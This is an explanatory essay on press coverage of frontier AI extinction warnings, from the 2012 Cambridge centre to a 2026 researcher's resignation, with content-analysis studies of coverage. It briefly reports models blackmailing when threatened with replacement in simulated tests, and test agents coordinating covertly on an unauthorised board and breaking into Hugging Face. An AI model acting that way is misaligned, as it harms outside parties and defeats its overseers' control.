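# How the press covers frontier AI risk, and what reduces sensationalism

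## When is a story about AI catastrophe sensational, and when is it only alarming?

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but never regain control of their affairs. Some researchers, including people who work at those companies, believe that frontier AI poses such a risk. When they say publicly that AI could cause mass death, extinction or loss of human control, they make a catastrophe claim. Most people encounter these claims in the news, after reporters, editors and headline writers have worked on them.

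Claims about AI catastrophe usually concern systems that do not exist yet. Superintelligence means AI that is more capable than humans, and many researchers expect it to arise through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors with little human involvement. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* ranks five scenarios in which a misaligned superintelligence kills everybody. In one, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine told to make paperclips converts all available matter, including people, into paperclips. The article objects that intelligence is not the same as power, since planning permission, courts and protesters would get in the way. Another scenario, which is as difficult to report as it is to refute, is that humans cannot know in advance how a superintelligence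 would kill them.

Experts disagree about how seriously to take the risk of AI catastrophe. In 2023 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and others signed a 22-word statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories kept it short because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it, according to *Q&A* (2023), an interview in the Columbia Journalism Review. The disagreement has continued. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) cites a survey by Grace and colleagues in which many of the 2,778 AI researchers surveyed gave meaningful probabilities to outcomes as bad as extinction. It also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes wide disagreement about the likelihood of losing control of AI.

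Reporters covering the risk of AI extinction have no past cases from which to estimate it, and experts disagree about it. The people who have seen unreleased models work for the companies that sell them, and critics suspect those companies of issuing warnings to advertise how powerful their products are. Axios, in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), reported that suspicion and countered it by citing months of conversations in which dozens of insiders had sounded increasingly worried. Its editors also conceded that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise".

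### Four words for different things

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and estimated the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade". Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, added that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, for the Associated Press (AP), that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. A burst of coverage followed.

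Critics of such coverage tend to confuse four ideas. One is agenda-setting, in which the amount of coverage affects which issues people think are important. If a month of Coxon stories led readers to rank AI above housing or crime, that would be agenda-setting, even if every story was flawless.

Framing means selecting and stressing some aspects of an issue so that a story suggests a particular problem, cause or remedy. Every story does this, and it isn't a fault. For example, two newspapers ran the same report by the news agency AFP under different headlines. The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026) put the danger of the technology first, while The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* put the conduct of the companies first. The first headline might lead readers to want safer technology, and the second might lead them to want regulation.

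Hype exaggerates what AI can do or will soon do, whether the tone is hopeful or fearful. Coxon's forecast of systems that can "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight" is hype if it turns out to be exaggerated, and a company could use the same words to attract investors.

A story is sensational when it presents a claim as more certain, imminent or dramatic than the evidence supports or the source stated. A story can be true to one and not the other. For example, a reporter who quotes an extreme claim exactly and attributes it to the speaker is faithful to the source. But the story still exaggerates the evidence if it lets readers assume that a laboratory has demonstrated what the speaker only fears.

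### Where the qualifiers go missing

A news item passes through several hands, and Coxon's sentence lost something in nearly all of them.

Sensationalism can start with how a source describes the risk. Hubinger gave his 10% figure in one post and added afterwards that he thought the risk from current models was low, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Anyone who copied only the first post unintentionally left out the caveat. Coxon's emphasis also shifted. In later interviews collected in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he told CNN "Right now there's no risk of extinction" and told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of the next year. Two reporters could each quote one of these remarks accurately and leave readers with opposite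 impressions.

Reporters then paraphrase, which can change a claim. According to TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026), Coxon had posted that he himself believed AI could kill everyone "without regulation". Coxon's sentence attributed the belief to "the people building AI" and did not contain that condition. The Daily Beast's *AI Insiders Issue Terrifying Warning to All Humanity* said all three Anthropic researchers had warned of extinction by 2030, although Hubinger's ten-year timeframe ends in 2036. Paraphrase can also weaken a claim. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), the version of the AP report carried by the American broadcaster PBS, changed "the people building AI" to "some" of them and "kill us all" to "threaten human life".

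Editors decide how much of the report runs, and in what order. PBS published a version on the evening of September 9, and Fortune published a longer one the next morning. In the longer version, Huamani mentions that sceptics regard such warnings as a sales technique and that Coxon denied this. The PBS version includes neither point. AP may have added them overnight, but either way the PBS audience didn't get them.

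Headlines are often written by someone other than the reporter and have little room for qualifications. La Nación's *Era investigador de Anthropic y renunció, preocupado por la IA* (2026) uses "podría" (could) in the body but "puede" (can) in the headline, inside quotation marks. The headline of Público's *Dimite un ingeniero de Anthropic y OpenAI* (2026) leaves out the people who believe AI "podrá" (will be able to) kill everyone, so the claim appears to be Coxon's own. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* is better because the verb "grow" conveys the main condition, that AI would first have to become more intelligent.

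A picture can't show that an event is only possible. Fortune used a photograph of Anthropic's website and logos on a screen, which is dull but accurate. A picture desk that wanted something livelier could have cited the source himself, Coxon, who told CBS News that the development of AI does not look very different from "Terminator".

Syndication spreads mistakes. AFP's opening sentence had Coxon accusing the companies of "playing with our lives", but his word was "gambling", as AFP's own quotation a few lines later shows. The Straits Times based its headline on the wrong word. The paper also placed an AI-generated summary above the article, according to which Anthropic "admits that it lacks a clear plan to control superintelligent AI". The summary attributed to the company roughly what one employee, Hubinger, had said on his own X account. Anthropic had not yet answered AFP's request for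 comment.

Finally, a link shared on social media typically shows a headline, a picture and perhaps a line of description, which is all that people see if they scroll past. Público's headline omits the words "creen que" (they believe that), but the description it supplied for sharing restores them directly beneath.

### Four checks

A published checklist for AI journalism runs to eighteen pitfalls. For catastrophe claims, four questions do most of the work:

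1. Does the reporter attribute the claim to the people who made it, and to nobody else?
2. Are its conditions and dates still there?
3. Does the reporter tell readers what supports it, whether an experiment, a trend, a model or somebody's judgment?
4. Do the headline and the picture match the text?

None of the four tests concerns tone. A frightening story can pass them all, because an accurate report of an extreme claim will be frightening. Axios called the warnings "chilling" and "self-evidently scary", but it also named the speakers, quoted them at length and told readers that nobody was describing an imminent threat. Its one clear error is in the opening sentence, which wrongly attributes the "this decade" timeline to all three researchers.

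Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* has a more lurid headline than most stories but handles evidence better, because it shows readers that the dispute is about mechanisms and that nobody has measured anything. The reporter noted that the numbers in circulation "sounded precise", then asked how software would actually kill 8.3 billion people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks extinction is the most likely outcome, suggested that a self-improving AI might synthesise life forms in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, compared that task to building Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece brings down the whole model. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove.

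The evidence question is the hardest to answer, because different kinds of evidence support different conclusions. Davila Montenegro gives the example of Anthropic's 2025 tests of 16 AI models in simulated companies. Under particular conditions, such as a threat of replacement, models resorted to blackmail. The tests exposed a dangerous mechanism, but they did not show how often it would operate in ordinary use or how likely extinction is.

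### How a warning becomes a deadline

Whether a report of Coxon's sentence is sensational or only alarming depends on how much of it the reporter keeps. Coxon attributed the belief to a group, called the outcome possible and gave a latest date. His claim also depends on a condition he explained only later, on CNN: current models cannot do this, and the danger lies in systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them. In a sceptical reply, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) grants that Coxon was in a position to describe common, though presumably not universal, thinking at the two companies. Coxon's testimony is therefore good evidence that people there are afraid, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Marcus complains that the media rarely separate what Coxon knows from what he is speculating about.

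A report about opinion becomes a statement about the world if it omits who holds the opinion, and a prediction if it also omits "could". Marcus's headline rebuts the prediction that AI "is going to" kill everyone by 2030, although his article has Coxon saying only that the species "might not" be here in five years. A rebuttal can therefore spread the deadline too. Coverage moves the date both earlier and later. The headline of Williamson (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, puts the later date in quotation marks, while the article quotes Coxon correctly.

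The most complete conversion of an alarming statement into a sensational one is Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, on a small site called Auton AI News. Coxon's sentence contained no percentage. The figure came from Hubinger, who said "more than" 10% over ten years. Chen's summary under the headline credits Hubinger correctly, so the headline contradicts the text as well as getting the attribution and dates wrong. The shorter period is a substantial change. If the risk were exactly 10% over ten years and the same in each year, a little over 4% would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger gave no such breakdown, and someone who expects the danger to come later would put the early share lower still. Getting a number for 2030 from his figure requires a further assumption, and Chen states none.

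A real forecast with a date needs more support than a warning, and Davila Montenegro sets out what is missing. The forecaster has to define the event, since evidence for one outcome, such as a major cyberattack, does not give the probability of another, such as human extinction. The forecaster then has to argue separately that dangerous capabilities will arrive, that somebody will deploy them, that they will defeat the safeguards, and that they will eliminate humanity, all by 2030. Multiplying guessed probabilities for these steps can mislead, because the uncertainties may be connected. A credible forecaster also explains which observations would change the forecast.

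Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects to the bare number for a different reason. In International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, he says that a fixed percentage makes the matter sound like "a roll of the dice". He argues that the chance is very low if the industry and governments choose well, and could be higher than the quoted figure if they choose badly. This argument suits him as the head of an AI company, but it is sound. A single percentage averages over choices nobody has made yet, so readers can't see how much the risk depends on those choices, which they might influence as voters.

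A short account can be honest and still alarming. A reporter could write that a former Anthropic researcher says people building AI believe future, self-improving systems could cause human extinction by the end of the decade, and that he sees no such risk from today's models.

### When the calm version is the wrong one

*AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial syndicated in The Korea Times, is a harder case because nearly every sentence in it is defensible. It reports Coxon's warning, acknowledges that former colleagues agreed, and reassures readers that extinction scenarios are "far from an expert consensus". It also says that recent incidents in which AI systems went rogue came mostly from lapses in oversight and engineering that known security practices can mitigate.

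Those sentences do not follow from one another. Experts can disagree about whether extinction is likely without agreeing that it is unlikely. On Davila Montenegro's reading, the *International AI Safety Report*, which the editorial cites, also recognises that preparation may need to begin early. The incidents involve present systems, but Coxon and Hubinger had both said that such systems pose little or no risk of extinction, so the editorial's reply repeats a point they had already granted. The editorial presents the claim as one former researcher's warning, although he was describing what people across the industry believe. It omits that the colleagues who agreed with him lead safety teams and that one of them had given a figure. It cites "numerous technical analyses" for the statement that extinction threats are close to implausible, but names none.

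An editorial may argue a side, and this one later calls for outside audits, disclosure of dangerous capabilities and more money for testing. But an editor who applied the four questions would send it back for problems with attribution, conditions and evidence, as they would an alarmist story. If the writers had included Hubinger's figure and named the analyses, they could still have advised against panic, and readers could have judged that advice.

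## How did coverage of AI catastrophe develop from 2012 to 2026?

In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched a news database for those two terms and found some 200 articles in the UK press, the earliest from 2007, about fifteen years before ChatGPT was released. In her reading, the discussion moved from speculation about something not yet real to increasingly urgent attempts at regulation.

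### A centre for "Terminator studies", 2012–13

In November 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, announced plans for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. They wanted to study technologies that might pose "extinction-level" risks, which the University of Cambridge described as ranging from biotechnology to artificial intelligence. Much of the press wrote about robots, although nuclear war and extreme climate change were also on the founders' list.

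BBC News' *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* had a picture of a Terminator robot at the top and summarised the films' plot. The headline and picture suggested malicious machines, but Price's own worry, quoted near the end, was about "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us".

The Register, a British technology site, exaggerated a remark by Tallinn. Price recalled the remark, made in a Copenhagen taxi, in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), an essay for the New York Times. Tallinn thought his own chance of dying in an AI-related accident was as high as his chance of dying from heart disease or cancer. The Register reported that he sometimes felt it was higher, and its headline turned that personal feeling into a factual claim about everyone, in quotation marks: "You're more likely to die from robots than cancer".

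A commenter on the web forum LessWrong tallied film references in the 16 stories linked in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012). Eight used a picture from the Terminator series and eleven mentioned it in the text. Somebody had found the links over two days, so the tally is weak evidence about the press as a whole. The only story that avoided both the Terminator films and HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (Coghlan, 2012), in New Scientist. It was still alarming, but it listed robots that escape human control alongside nuclear war, laboratory-made plagues and climate change.

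The founders had wanted attention. A project manager at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote in the same thread that the centre had run a "deliberate and well-orchestrated 'media splash' campaign". Rees, one of the three founders, told Brooke Gladstone, host of WNYC Studios' *On the Media*, that the generally positive response had amazed him. Gladstone had opened the item with a clip from *The Terminator*. She admitted that she had fallen for it like everyone else, and that the likelihood of an event "really doesn't play into it very much" when the media decide how much coverage to give. When she asked Rees which existential risk he thought least likely, he named the runaway computer, the danger reporters had built the story around.

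Sensational coverage may have made readers less worried about AI catastrophe. *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, argues that people dismiss a message when it looks silly, and that pictures of red-eyed robot heads turn a research subject into "the domain of boffins pondering terminators". Reporters also copy one another and take their impressions from earlier coverage, so each round distorts the subject further. The post offers no measurements, but it describes a harm of sensationalism other than panic.

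### The open letter of January 2015

Hawking and Musk made AI catastrophe a celebrity subject. In December 2014 Hawking warned that AI could end the human race, and Musk had already called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The following month the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risks, published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. It called for research into making AI reliable and useful to society as well as more capable, and its strongest warning was of "potential pitfalls". According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the signatories included DeepMind's three founders, Microsoft's research director and Stuart Russell, a leading AI professor, as well as Bostrom, Hawking and Musk.

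The technology site CNET's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015) opened with "a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though Statt did say such a machine was decades away. ITPro's headline, *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"*, named a physicist rather than the AI researchers. The University of Washington's headline, *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015), was accurate and used the letter's own adjectives, but a commercial news outlet probably wouldn't have run it.

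Popular Science replied the same week with *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its writer pointed out that neither CNET nor BBC News had quoted anyone who worked on the letter, and interviewed two people who did. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that one purpose of the letter was to calm the hysteria, and that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the institute, was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence. A Cambridge researcher had made a similar complaint in 2014, in *Article in the Guardian about CSER*, after the Guardian dropped qualifiers from text the researcher had supplied.

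Popular Science was right about the missing interviews, but it exaggerated when it told readers that journalists "are lying to you". The letter's companion document had a section on superintelligence, and several signatories were known for warning about it. Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research grants and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. The magazine added an update conceding that it had underplayed the institute's interest in the subject. The institute seems to have minded the coverage less than the magazine did, since its announcement, Galef (2015), *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, lists CNET and the BBC among its sample media coverage.

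### Researchers object to the pictures, 2019

By 2019 AI researchers were complaining about the Terminator, and BBC News' *Why Terminator: Dark Fate is sending a shudder through AI labs* collected their objections when a new film in the series came out. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the techniques behind modern AI, said the films did not match how people build AI systems. Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath skipped over stories with Terminator stills as if they were advertisements, and the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence assumed they were clickbait. Bryson suggested photographing AI developers' cubicles instead. The article itself used pictures of the Terminator, and its writer asked readers whether they would have clicked without one.

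The researchers said the pictures were misleading, and they also forecast that superintelligence was remote. Edward Grefenstette, then at Facebook, said of uncontrollable, all-powerful AI, "that's not going to happen". Bengio said that the best systems could not even control the body of a mouse and that superintelligence was very far off. He later changed his mind about the danger and signed the 2023 extinction statement. His advice to drop pictures of killer robots was still sound, because a humanoid with a gun misrepresents the problem however near it is. But reporters who had treated the forecast as settled would have had to revise their coverage.

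### Company chiefs sign up, 2023

After ChatGPT's release, the warnings came from people who built the technology. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another letter, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The Financial Times, quoted by Nerlich, reported that "more than a thousand eminent individuals" had signed. In May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google and began to speak about existential risk. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety released the 22-word statement on extinction.

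News coverage led with the word "extinction", but the scenarios behind it were more varied. The BBC's summary, which Nerlich reproduces, included AI-designed chemical weapons, misinformation, the concentration of power in a few hands, and people growing dependent on machines as in the film *Wall-E*. A week later, an adviser to the British prime minister said that within two years AI could become powerful enough to kill many humans. In a cartoon that Nerlich describes, a man in a pub shortens this to "AI could kill humans within two years" and looks forward to no longer worrying about climate change. Omitting "powerful enough" turns the adviser's forecast about AI's capability into a forecast about deaths.

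TIME's June cover read "THE END OF HUMANITY", with the letters A and I highlighted in the last word. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites the cover as an example of a press "flooded with doomsday scenarios", along with a headline about evil superhuman robots rising up "Like the Terminator!" TIME had good reason to report on the cover's subject, a warning that heads of AI companies had just signed, but the cover text stated the outcome without the word "risk".

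Some journalists were unhappy with their profession's coverage. Fast Company Middle East's *The media has to be extra careful when covering AI* said that nobody had established how the statement came about, and that broadcasters had let signatories deliver "schlocky science fiction, unchallenged, on television". In the same week, several mainstream outlets made a worse mistake, reporting that an AI-controlled drone had killed its operator in a simulated US Air Force test. No simulation had taken place; an Air Force official had described a thought experiment, and reporters had relied on a blog post that presented it as an event.

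### The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, attacked a real company, and many newsrooms had trouble understanding what had happened. Between July 11 and 13, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not conclude until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, and it published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in late August.

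METR, which evaluates AI models, published the most striking details at the same time, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored. The incident was therefore strong evidence that a company could lose control of its agents, but there was no sign that the agents meant to harm people.

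Brett Neely, who edits NPR's AI coverage, said in its October 10 broadcast *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story is both tough and exciting* that his team had not grasped the gravity of the attack at first and had needed several days to respond in a way he felt good about. The information had come out "in dribs and drabs", as a series of technical disclosures. In 2023, by contrast, editors had covered a drone attack that never took place, because somebody had already told it as a story with a victim and a twist.

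### Seven posts, September 2026

Coxon's resignation was much easier to report. He published seven posts on X on the evening of September 8, Pacific time, according to the personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) was on The Next Web by half past midnight in California and included Hubinger's reply. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported more than 125 million views of his main post. By September 13, paddo counted 169 million views for the thread, 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, which was also over safety. X counts views rather than people, so neither number shows how many people read the posts.

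The sentence about dying by the end of the decade came from the third of the seven posts. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ ran all seven in translation, including Coxon's optimism about the potential for coordination, under the headline *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* ("Blood-curdling AI confession"). He described the Hugging Face attack as a warning shot that had made agreements between American laboratories more feasible. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully in the press to sound reasonable and voice their fears in private. If he is right, a reporter who relies on official interviews will understate how frightened the industry is. The suspicion that the warnings are advertising implies the opposite, and outsiders can't easily check either claim.

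Mint also reported that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left before his shares vested. Leaving the shares behind counts against the idea that he was promoting the company. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared what would happen as competitive pressure grew.

Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Coxon decided to leave on his own, then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice, and that researchers at safety nonprofits quickly amplified his posts. Some of these nonprofits have funders connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Opponents of regulation saw a coordinated plot. The profile supports the amplification but relies on Coxon's word about his decision, and what it describes falls well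 short of a plot. Organised publicity was also not new to the field, which had arranged a media splash in 2012. Coxon rejected the label "whistleblower" because he had revealed no company secrets.

On September 9, Hinton called Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "not unreasonable" on the BBC's Newsnight. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied "Wow. Oh my god." Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* uses the exchange to argue that journalists asked remarkably few questions about where such claims came from and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. That is a fair description of this exchange, since the obvious next question was what the estimate rested on.

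National outlets then made the same mistake as a small AI news site and attributed Hubinger's figure to other people. On ABC's evening news of September 15, David Muir attributed the "greater than 10% chance" to "a former AI researcher", although Hubinger still worked at Anthropic and Coxon was the one who had left. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us all*, wrote that Coxon put the probability at about 10% and that Amodei "publicly agreed with this assessment". Amodei did not endorse a number in the statement paddo quotes: "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Two days after O'Connell's essay, The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) attributed the figure to an Anthropic "whistleblower" and moved the deadline forward to the next World Cup.

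The Irish Times article improved as it went on. It cited a 2023 study in which 89 forecasters and other experts put the chance of extinction from AI by the end of the century at 0.38%, and another in which nine forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. The figures are not directly comparable because they cover different outcomes and dates, but readers could see how little the experts agreed. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, had written that such predictions "are all over the place because we are clueless".

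### Amodei's essay and the network news

On Saturday, September 12, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Amodei also warned that within a year a swarm of AI agents might be capable of "taking over the entire internet". On CNN, he objected to bare percentages. paddo summed up the essay as "a plan to keep building", which is defensible because Amodei proposed that AI development continue, though more slowly and under supervision.

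Fox News' *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (2026) quotes the opening of NBC's Today programme on the Monday, when Savannah Guthrie announced a "Doomsday warning!" and reported that leading AI developers wanted a slowdown because humanity was at risk. Her guest, Josh Tyrangiel of The Atlantic, said that people should be "extremely worried" and described the Hugging Face attack, which had happened two months earlier. Guthrie then raised "apocalyptic outcomes". The programme used the attack to support a claim about extinction, but the attack is not strong enough evidence for that claim.

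The next evening, ABC covered the story as a political dispute. Muir led with President Trump, who had called the warnings a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a president with a high IQ, while three rival companies agreed it was time to slow down. According to Hindustan Times, China responded by accusing the American executives of "fearmongering". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, praised Coxon's courage and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

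Fox's columnist objected that the networks were offering "forecasts, not facts". The column is partisan and quotes the most excitable moments, so it is poor evidence of what the broadcasts were like as a whole. Its complaint is also only partly right. Guthrie's opening words were sensational, but the executives' appeal, the president's answer and the attack in July were all facts, and a newsroom that ignored them would have missed one of the main stories of the month.

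Newspaper headlines were often more careful. O'Connell, who had spent months among people worried about AI for a book published in 2017, accused the international media of working themselves into an anxious sweat. As evidence, he quotes the New York Times headline "AI could possibly end humanity. How are humans supposed to process that?" and the Financial Times headline "Why the AI race has its creators fearing human extinction". The first hedges its claim with both "could" and "possibly", and the second attributes the fear to AI's creators. Both are much more restrained than "RISE of the MACHINES". The biggest change since 2012 was where such stories appeared, and O'Connell's observation that these ideas are "no longer remotely fringe" explains his unease better than the headlines' wording does.

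### What newsrooms said about it

Journalists soon began to examine the coverage itself. On September 19, On the Media released the episode *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026). Three days later, Linehan (2026) wrote in an Irish Times media column, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

Neely gave the fullest account from inside a newsroom. He told NPR's listeners that the Coxon story had quickened the pace of work and that the audience and NPR's programmes wanted more coverage, but he did not think it had changed how his team covered AI. The visible difference was that NPR explained more. In the week after the resignation, he edited a basic conversation about why anyone feared for humanity, which tried to separate hyperbole from what should concern people. Later, his colleague Huo Jingnan looked into the outside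 evaluators to whom Anthropic and OpenAI had promised access. The evaluators told her they did not get enough time with the models, and researchers said test results poorly predict how a model will behave in use.

Neely also wanted reporters to cover harms that people face now, not only whether somebody was "building Skynet", the rogue computer network in the Terminator films. Journalists still used that reference in 2026, as they had in 2012, even when arguing against it, as Neely was. When the host asked whether his team ever felt like the "doomer desk", he answered that disruption was already visible while many of the benefits were "still a little bit theoretical". NPR had announced a grant for this work from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism that same week, and Neely said the funder would have no say over the coverage.

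### Old panics and new evidence

The sceptical columns that followed mostly appealed to history. The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (October 26, 2026) called the end of the world "one of humanity’s oldest catch cries". TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* recalled that newspapers in the 1940s called early computers "the controlled monster". It also cited the "grey goo" of self-replicating nanomachines that Eric Drexler imagined in 1986 and later regretted naming. The Royal Society investigated nanotechnology and found that scenario too remote to concern regulators. These cases are a good reason to ask for evidence before believing a frightening forecast, but they can't show that the evidence is missing this time. The TechCentral.ie columnist conceded that alarms from AI's own architects were "a genuinely new development".

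As Prospect observes, Coxon's claims were old, and by 2023 Hinton and the heads of the leading companies had already put their names to such warnings. In 2026, though, employees responsible for safety gave estimates of the danger while still working for the company they were describing, and their chief executive said he largely agreed with the colleague who had resigned. Reporters could also ask OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators about an attack that had taken place. By contrast, when the Royal Society looked into grey goo, nobody had built a self-replicating nanomachine that could escape.

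## Is the coverage as sensational as its critics say?

Some critics say AI coverage is too negative, and others say it is too credulous. According to an essay republished by Nieman Lab, a journalism site, many computer scientists and technologists privately object to relentlessly negative stories about "killer robots". The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt calls the result an "AI panic". The Pulitzer Center (2025), an American organisation that supports reporting, says companies and the media stress AI's revolutionary powers and seldom ask whether the tools work.

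Both camps can cite examples. To go beyond examples, several teams have used content analysis to study AI coverage, collecting many articles and coding them all by the same rules, either by hand or with software. Their results don't fully support either complaint, and at first sight they also conflict with one another.

### Mostly business, before ChatGPT

Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, the original version of the Nieman Lab essay, cites a review in which Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors examined 30 published studies. They found a strong increase in the volume of reporting and "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". The review dates from 2023, so most of the coverage it draws on predates ChatGPT. *Factsheet 7 Media Coverage*, from the German research centre CAIS, gives a similar history. AI was a niche subject until the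 mid-2010s, and the reporting that followed was mostly optimistic and focused on benefits.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examines 208 articles with AI as the central topic, published from July 2021 to June 2022 in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, and they agreed closely on the part of the sample that was checked. Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%.

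That lean towards benefits depends on one newspaper. The Wall Street Journal supplied 100 of the 208 articles, and benefits dominated in 58% of the Journal's articles. The other two papers combined leaned towards costs, with costs dominating in 46% of their articles and benefits in 34%.

The most common criticism, made in 53% of the articles, was that AI had shortcomings. Disappointment was more common than grand promises. The New York Times, for example, called IBM's Watson "a sobering example of the pitfalls of technological hype". The promises usually took up a sentence or two and came from people with a stake in the product. Fears of mass job losses appeared in five articles, and a threat to humanity's existence in "a few". The word "superintelligence" was almost absent, and writers who used it were usually criticising the idea.

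An article's tone was closely related to whom the reporter quoted. Benefits dominated in 71% of the articles that quoted only people invested in the AI product under discussion, and in 12% of those that quoted no such people. Only 32 articles quoted former company employees, and these leaned towards costs, by 56% to 31%. Coxon would have belonged to that group, but Hubinger and Amodei still worked at Anthropic when they gave their warnings. The tendency for insiders to be positive and outsiders critical may therefore hold for products on sale but not for predictions about superintelligence.

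### More warnings, after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared AI coverage in the six months before and after the release. They used 5,846 articles from 18 popular, free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India.

Software sorted the sentences that mentioned AI by semantic frame, the type of situation a word calls up. The verb "warn", for instance, calls up a situation with a speaker and a topic. The researchers picked out the frames about danger, including risk, weapons, crime and deception. At least one of these appeared in 37.7% of articles before the launch and 44.8% after it. The share for the warning frame tripled.

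Two annotators then read 400 sentences that contained a danger frame, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. In the rest of the earlier sentences, AI was neutral or was protecting somebody. The share of sentences with a broad or unspecified threat roughly doubled, to 28% by one annotator's count and 30.5% by the other's.

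Ryazanov and colleagues describe the shift as a move towards alarmism, which is a stronger claim than their measurements support. Much of the increase came from specific dangers such as email fraud and cheating in exams, and a report that criminals are using chatbots to write better scams may be both alarming and correct. The growth in unspecified threats is better evidence for the critics, because readers cannot check a danger that nobody has described.

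The number of articles changed much more than their content did. The 18 sites went from an average of 132 articles a month to 842. Given the shares above, articles with some language of danger rose from about 50 a month to about 377, a more than sevenfold increase, although their share of AI coverage rose by only seven percentage points. Critics who felt they were living through a panic may have been noticing the volume of coverage.

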